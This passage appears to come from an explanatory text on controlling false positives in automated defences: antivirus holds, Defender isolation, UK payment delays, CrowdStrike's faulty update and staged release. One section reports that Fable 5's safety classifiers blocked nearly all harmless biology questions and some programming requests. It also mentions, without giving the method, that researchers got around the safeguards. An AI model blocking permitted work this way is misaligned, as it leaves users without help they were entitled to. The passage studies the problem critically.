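Ten-second holds on a million harmless files would waste about 2,800 hours of people's time, but no one would lose a file. Microsoft receives a copy of each file, which can be a problem if the contents are confidential. An organisation that forbids uploading samples can't use the feature.

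Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) reports that a neural network in the company's cloud service analysed and blocked a new variant of the Spora ransomware within seconds. This shows that such a short hold can be long enough, but one success chosen by the vendor doesn't show how often it is. The hold also doesn't protect against a wrong final verdict. If the cloud service judges a harmless program to be malware, the ten-second delay on one computer becomes a block on every computer that encounters the program.

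### Cutting off a computer in two minutes

Holding one file does little to stop an intruder who already controls a computer. For such cases, Microsoft has developed automatic attack disruption, which combines signals from devices, user accounts, email and cloud applications to identify what the attacker controls. It uses several kinds of machine-learning model, from decision trees to small language models, along with other detectors.

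The responses Microsoft lists for Defender differ in strength. Defender can "contain" a user, which stops the account from reaching protected computers but leaves it active in the company's login system, or it can disable the account. It can make other computers refuse traffic from a suspicious device, or isolate the device from nearly the whole network.

Microsoft describes how Defender isolated a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, after an employee opened a malicious file. Two detection engines raised an alert in the same second. Defender took 102 seconds to connect the alerts and choose isolation, then another 26 seconds to carry it out, a speed few human teams could have matched. Isolation stopped the malicious program from downloading its next component, and the company's analysts took over only after that.

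Microsoft requires a precision of at least 99% for containment actions and measures it on production data. It judges which actions were correct by combining its models' output, signals from several products and its experts' classification of incidents, so the measured precision isn't independent of the system being evaluated.

A new detector also needs a long record to show that it meets such a standard. By the rule of three from the first section, it needs about 300 actions without an error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong. Microsoft first runs detectors in audit mode, where they record verdicts without acting, so that only part of the testing affects customers' operations. It then releases them gradually.

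Customers can exempt particular users, groups of devices and network addresses from automated responses, although Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it because attackers may exploit these exemptions. They can also choose intermediate levels of automation for a group of devices. At one level, Defender needs approval to change anything in core system folders but acts without it elsewhere. This compromise is sensible because a mistake in those folders can disable the whole computer.

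An analyst reverses an action by selecting the device or account and releasing it. Microsoft also lists the actions still in force, since large organisations can otherwise lose track of them. Isolation ends automatically after a set time if nobody intervenes.

An automatic action should never disable the channel needed to undo it. When Microsoft Defender isolates a device, the device stays connected to Defender and can still receive the order to release it. McAfee's 2010 update, by contrast, cut computers off from the network they needed for the repair.

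### Four business days for a payment

Payment firms can wait longer than antivirus software. Since 30 October 2024, UK law has allowed them to delay certain suspicious bank transfers for up to four business days. The rule targets authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades someone to send money from their own account. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the firms, sets out the conditions in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024).

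The firm must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The FCA interprets this as requiring an objective factual basis, short of certainty but more than speculation. According to the guidance, an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, because even customers with stable habits sometimes make one. The same caution applies to the novelty detectors described earlier.

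If a customer orders a transfer on a Monday, the firm has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds for delaying it. By then it must also tell the customer about the delay, the reason and anything it needs from them, unless the law forbids this or the firm comes to suspect the customer too. The firm can hold the payment until the end of Friday, but only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide, such as the police or the recipient's bank. It must send the payment as soon as it establishes that the payment should go ahead. The rule covers sterling transfers within the UK, but not card payments that the recipient initiates.

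The money stays in the customer's account and earns interest, but the customer can't spend it. If the delay causes late fees or interest charges, the firm has to cover them, whether or not it eventually sends the payment. It doesn't have to compensate for wider losses, such as a missed investment. This gives firms some reason to avoid needless delays, but a customer making a legitimate payment may still bear most of the cost.

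Delays can also affect people not involved in the decision. Some companies told the FCA that a merchant might assume a delayed order had been cancelled and keep the goods, then receive the payment days later.

Unlike a refusal, a delay also produces labels. The firm contacts the customer within days, and the FCA expects it to record the grounds for suspicion, the length of the delay and whether it sent the payment. The firm could use these records to find a detection rule that mostly delays honest customers, although the labels, like other customer confirmations, aren't perfect. The guidance appeared less than a month after the rule took effect, so it contains no evidence of how much fraud the delays prevent or how many honest payments they hold up.

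### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

Developers of AI models must decide how to handle requests that might help someone commit a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that examine each request. The classifiers are smaller AI models trained on examples based on a written set of rules. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy Fable's abilities into another model, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened.

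For an honest user, a weaker answer is usually much better than none. The user can also switch back to Fable, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the original request may trigger the classifier again if it is still part of the conversation. The classifiers also check files and search results the model reads, so a passage the user never wrote can cause the switch. Software that uses Fable through Anthropic's API gets no substitute answer unless its developer has set one up. For some categories, Anthropic charges for a blocked request even if the user gets no output.

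At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct detections and counts sessions instead of harmless requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also averages over people with very different interests, and a biology student might encounter the classifier much more often than a programmer.

An unsigned outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice academic questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects, and the classifier blocked 43. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology and 11 in virology, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The blocked questions produced errors, so the milder action of giving a weaker answer didn't work in that setting.

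The sample is small, but 15 blocks out of 15 leave little doubt that the classifiers block biology prompts. Larger tests had similar results. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as failures. The classifiers must have stopped more than a third of the questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" caused a switch at first.

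Most of these errors were deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology requests at launch because it could not yet reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, and waiting until it could would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August, it retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to another model by about 85% in its tests. By then a newer model, Opus 5, was answering the flagged biology requests.

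Progress on cybersecurity was less steady. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked their technique in more than 99% of cases. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flagged harmless programming requests more often. *Made with Fable 5.1* later reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Anthropic's programming tool. Part of that drop comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, so the figure overstates how much better the classifier has become at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

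Substitution can also make operators less careful about false positives. If a weaker answer does a fifth of the harm of a refusal, a company can wrongly flag five times as many requests for the same total harm. That may be reasonable when a missed threat could be catastrophic, but only if users can see when a substitution happens and report mistakes. A Fable safeguard on requests about developing advanced language models was initially invisible to users. Anthropic made it visible after complaints and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

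### CrowdStrike's faulty update

A milder action does less harm to each item, and vendors can limit how many items a faulty detection reaches by releasing it gradually. The incident that did most to spread gradual release among security companies was not a false positive.

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to new detection content that engineers had written, separate from the company's machine-learning models, so this was not a case of a classifier mistaking a harmless item for a threat. The content required a comparison with a 21st piece of data, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

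The test cases had not exposed the error because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. Ten days after the update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again.

CrowdStrike then changed how it releases such content. Each update now goes first to a small group of computers (a canary deployment), then to successively larger groups (rings). After each step, the company waits and collects data before continuing or withdrawing the update. It expects this to catch sudden increases in false positives as well as crashes. Customers can choose when and where they receive updates. In its *PIR Executive Summary* (2024), CrowdStrike also promised to test rollback, the return to an earlier version.

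Microsoft requires security companies in its partner programme to follow similar practices: releasing updates gradually through deployment rings, monitoring the effects and testing their incident response (Microsoft, *The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). Microsoft also staggers its own Defender updates and suggests that customers who manage the monthly updates start with their less valuable devices. Staging evidently did not keep the faulty DigiCert detection from reaching many customers in 2026.

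### When speed should win

Suppose a vendor releases a new detection to 1% of the computers it protects for the first hour, instead of to all of them at once. If the detection is faulty and someone stops it at the end of that hour, the staged release avoids about 99% of the wrong blocks that a full release would have caused in that time. But the other 99% of computers go without the new protection for that hour.

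To compare the two, suppose that one detection in 200 is faulty. A faulty detection blocks a harmless file on a tenth of the computers it reaches, at a cost of $100 for each affected computer. A successful attack costs $2,000. In an hour, an ordinary new threat reaches ten of the million computers, and a fast-spreading worm, a program that copies itself between computers, reaches 100.

| Expected cost of the first hour | Release to all | Release to 1% |
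|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks | $50,000 | $500 |
| Attacks that the delay lets through, ordinary threat | $0 | $19,800 |
| Attacks that the delay lets through, worm | $0 | $198,000 |
| Total, ordinary threat | $50,000 | $20,300 |
| Total, worm | $50,000 | $198,500 |

Staging is the better choice against the ordinary threat, and immediate release is better against the worm. In general, let $q$ be the probability that the detection is faulty, $w$ the wrong blocks per computer in an hour if it is, and $v$ the attacks per computer in an hour that it would stop. Staging is worthwhile if

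$$q\,w\,C_B > v\,C_M$$

With these figures, the two sides are equal when 25 of the million computers are attacked in an hour. The table probably understates the danger of a worm because each infected computer can infect others. If infections double every ten minutes, they multiply by 64 in an hour.

The vendor can avoid much of this conflict by releasing the new detection everywhere at once but limiting it to holding files for the first hour. If a wrong hold costs $2, the expected cost of the release falls from $50,000 to $1,000. That is cheaper than staging the release against either threat, as long as the hold stops the attack. Once an hour has passed without signs of trouble, the vendor can allow quarantine or deletion.

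A staged release works only if the error shows up in the early group and somebody notices it. If a faulty detection matches a program found on one computer in 10,000, an early group of 10,000 will contain about one copy, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none. A full release to a million computers would hit about 100. Complaints can also arrive too late. Microsoft's first recorded status update on EX1227432 came 15 hours after the incident began, so an hour-long trial that relied on complaints would probably have ended without a warning. For items already on disk, however, staging is more useful than a quick stop, because a scan can work through most of them before anyone reacts, while a 1% release exposes only 1% of them.

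### Trial runs, protected lists and automatic stops

A silent trial run can find errors that a small early group misses. The vendor sends the detection to all computers but has it only record matches. If a supposedly rare trojan turns up on 5% of the computers within an hour, an engineer can suspect a mistake without examining any files. The trial provides no protection while it lasts, so it suits broad rules better than urgent ones. If the number of matches looks normal, someone still has to check a sample of them.

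A protected list names items that the classifier may not remove without a person's approval, such as Windows system files and root certificates. It would have stopped McAfee from deleting a system program and Defender from deleting the DigiCert certificates. The list should identify files by their exact contents or signature, because malware can easily copy a name. It should block the removal but not the alert, in case a trusted item really is dangerous. Microsoft's approval setting for core folders offers a similar safeguard, but it might not have protected the certificates, which Defender removed from the Windows registry.

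A cap limits how many actions a detection can trigger in an hour. In the earlier example, a classifier that quarantined 100,000 files an hour took about 21,700 wrong actions in 13 minutes. A cap of 1,000 an hour would have limited these to 1,000. But a real outbreak will also reach the cap, so the system needs a safe response when that happens, such as holding further files and calling an engineer.

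An automatic stop, or circuit breaker, responds to signs of error rather than to volume alone. Meta's breaker counts successful appeals. An antivirus vendor could count files that administrators restore from quarantine, or computers that stop reporting after an update. The last signal would work even when users can't complain because their computers no longer start.

A system can also let its verdicts expire. If an entry in Meta's hash bank had lapsed after 90 days unless a moderator confirmed it, the Colombian police cartoon might have left the bank without an appeal. Attackers could wait for an entry to expire and post the same material again, so permanent entries make sense for material such as child-abuse images that specialists have verified. Exceptions can expire too, as in Microsoft's email service, which removes certain allow entries 45 days after their last use. This clears out unused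 exceptions but can bring back a false positive if nobody has fixed the rule that caused it.

Finally, engineers can practise withdrawing a detection and reversing the actions it triggered. Reversing them requires a log of every action and a copy of everything the software removed. Practice might have exposed the bugs that delayed Microsoft's rollback in February 2026. A realistic exercise would include customers who receive no automatic updates and computers that have lost their connection.

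### Measured results and engineering judgement

Only some of these controls have published measurements. Anthropic has figures for how often its classifiers intervene, and Microsoft has a precision threshold and a timed case for attack disruption. Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, and none measures the harm that the milder action prevented. The argument for staged release, protected lists, caps, expiry dates and rehearsed rollback rests mainly on engineering judgement and on incidents that these controls might have contained.

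A protected list doesn't need an experiment to justify it, because a list that bars the deletion of a root certificate will prevent that error if the software enforces it. The right cap or trial length is much less obvious. A vendor could compare trial lengths by randomly assigning non-urgent detections to a one-hour or six-hour trial and counting the wrong blocks and missed threats in each group. It could also record how many actions it later reversed and how long each reversal took, which would give an estimate of $T$ for each restored item.
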